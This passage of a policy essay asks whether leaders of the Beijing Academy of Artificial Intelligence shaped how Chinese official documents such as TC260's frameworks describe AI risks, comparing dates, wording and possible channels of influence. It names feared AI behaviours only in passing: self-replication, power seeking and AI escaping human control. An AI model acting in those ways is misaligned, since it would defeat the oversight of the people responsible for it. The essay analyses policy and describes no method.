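BAAI's leaders use official vocabulary mostly when they talk about development or ordinary safety. Wang told reporters in November 2026 that robots should be "safe and controllable", the words Xi had used in the heading of his second point that July. Xi also said that AI was moving from the "digital world" to the "physical world", a distinction Wang likes to make. The phrases are too common in Chinese technology policy to tell who took them from whom, but they show that Wang's way of talking about risk would not surprise an official.

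BAAI's leaders usually warned of the more extreme dangers before official Chinese sources did. In 2021, Huang put his name to an argument about self-improving machines and catastrophe, three years before TC260 described such a scenario. Zhang warned of extinction at a state forum two years and eight months before *Qiushi* published a warning about a threat to human survival. Huang also anticipated a question Xi asked in July 2026 about how people should get along with machines that think. BAAI had made the relationship between people and AI the theme of its conference that June.

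None of this proves that the leaders influenced official language. If they did, it was most likely through the Beijing statement of March 2024, which the scientists presented to senior officials. Six months later TC260 wrote about self-replication and power seeking, two of the dangers that the signers had named. But TC260's February 2024 standard for generative AI had already covered self-replication, so the scientists may have encouraged an existing concern.

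Other people also had better access to officials. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, said in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". TC260's 2026 framework includes the question of whether the speed and direction of AI's development will go beyond what people can predict and control (超出人类的预判和掌控). Zheng's wording is closer to the framework's than any remark by a BAAI leader, though the similarity could easily be a coincidence. Well-known foreign scientists were making similar arguments to Chinese officials, and the incidents of 2026 would have worried regulators even if no one had warned them.

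BAAI does have channels to officials, including its membership of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Several institutions set up the association "with the support of the government", according to one official. Experts from leading laboratories and companies also helped to write TC260's second framework. Scientists could use such channels to warn officials, but they could also pick up official phrases through them.

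### Permission, uncertainty or convergence

The known warnings from BAAI's leaders blame laboratories, competition between countries or the technology itself, and none blames the Chinese government. The leaders may therefore be staying within permitted limits on whom they blame. It is less plausible that they stay within permitted limits in everything they say about AI, because they should then avoid contradicting clear official positions. Huang's remark about control is hard to reconcile with that, since by June 2026 the premier had said that humans should always control AI and TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle. One could argue that whatever a Chinese newspaper prints must have been permitted, but then no published statement could ever count against the broader claim.

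Another possible explanation is that the academy's leaders speak out where policy is unsettled. This explains the early warnings well. When Huang signed the pause letter in March 2023, Beijing had not yet published its Global AI Governance Initiative, and when Zhang gave his keynote a year later, TC260 had not yet described a loss of control in its framework. Policy remained unsettled long afterwards. In 2025, CAICT and TC260 differed greatly in how much importance they gave to loss of control, and Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law yet.

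If this account is right, the leaders should say less about a question once the state has taken a position on it. That may have happened with slowing AI development. Huang defended the pause letter in mid-2025, but there is no sign that he has asked for another pause since *Qiushi*'s website and Global Times rejected the idea in 2026. This is weak evidence, because only a few months have passed and he had begun to prefer stronger defences before those articles appeared. His remark about control again fits the account badly, because officials had already taken a position on that question.

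Official language may also have moved towards theirs. The dates clearly support this for extinction and loss of control, dangers that officials and party writers did not name in 2023 but now describe. But officials have hardly moved on slowing down, and Huang has moved in the opposite direction on control. By 2026 the government was making detailed plans to keep control of AI, but Huang no longer believed this was possible.

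The second account best explains why BAAI's leaders could speak so freely, and the third describes how the official texts changed afterwards. Both could be true even if the leaders did not cause the change. The law that the planning agency has promised will show how far the state's position has moved better than another essay would. If the law lets the State Council suspend AI development, as Zhou wants, official policy will have come much closer to the shutdowns that Zhang endorsed at Oxford. If it adds only labels, filing requirements and content tests, official policy will remain about as far from Zhang's position as it was in 2023.
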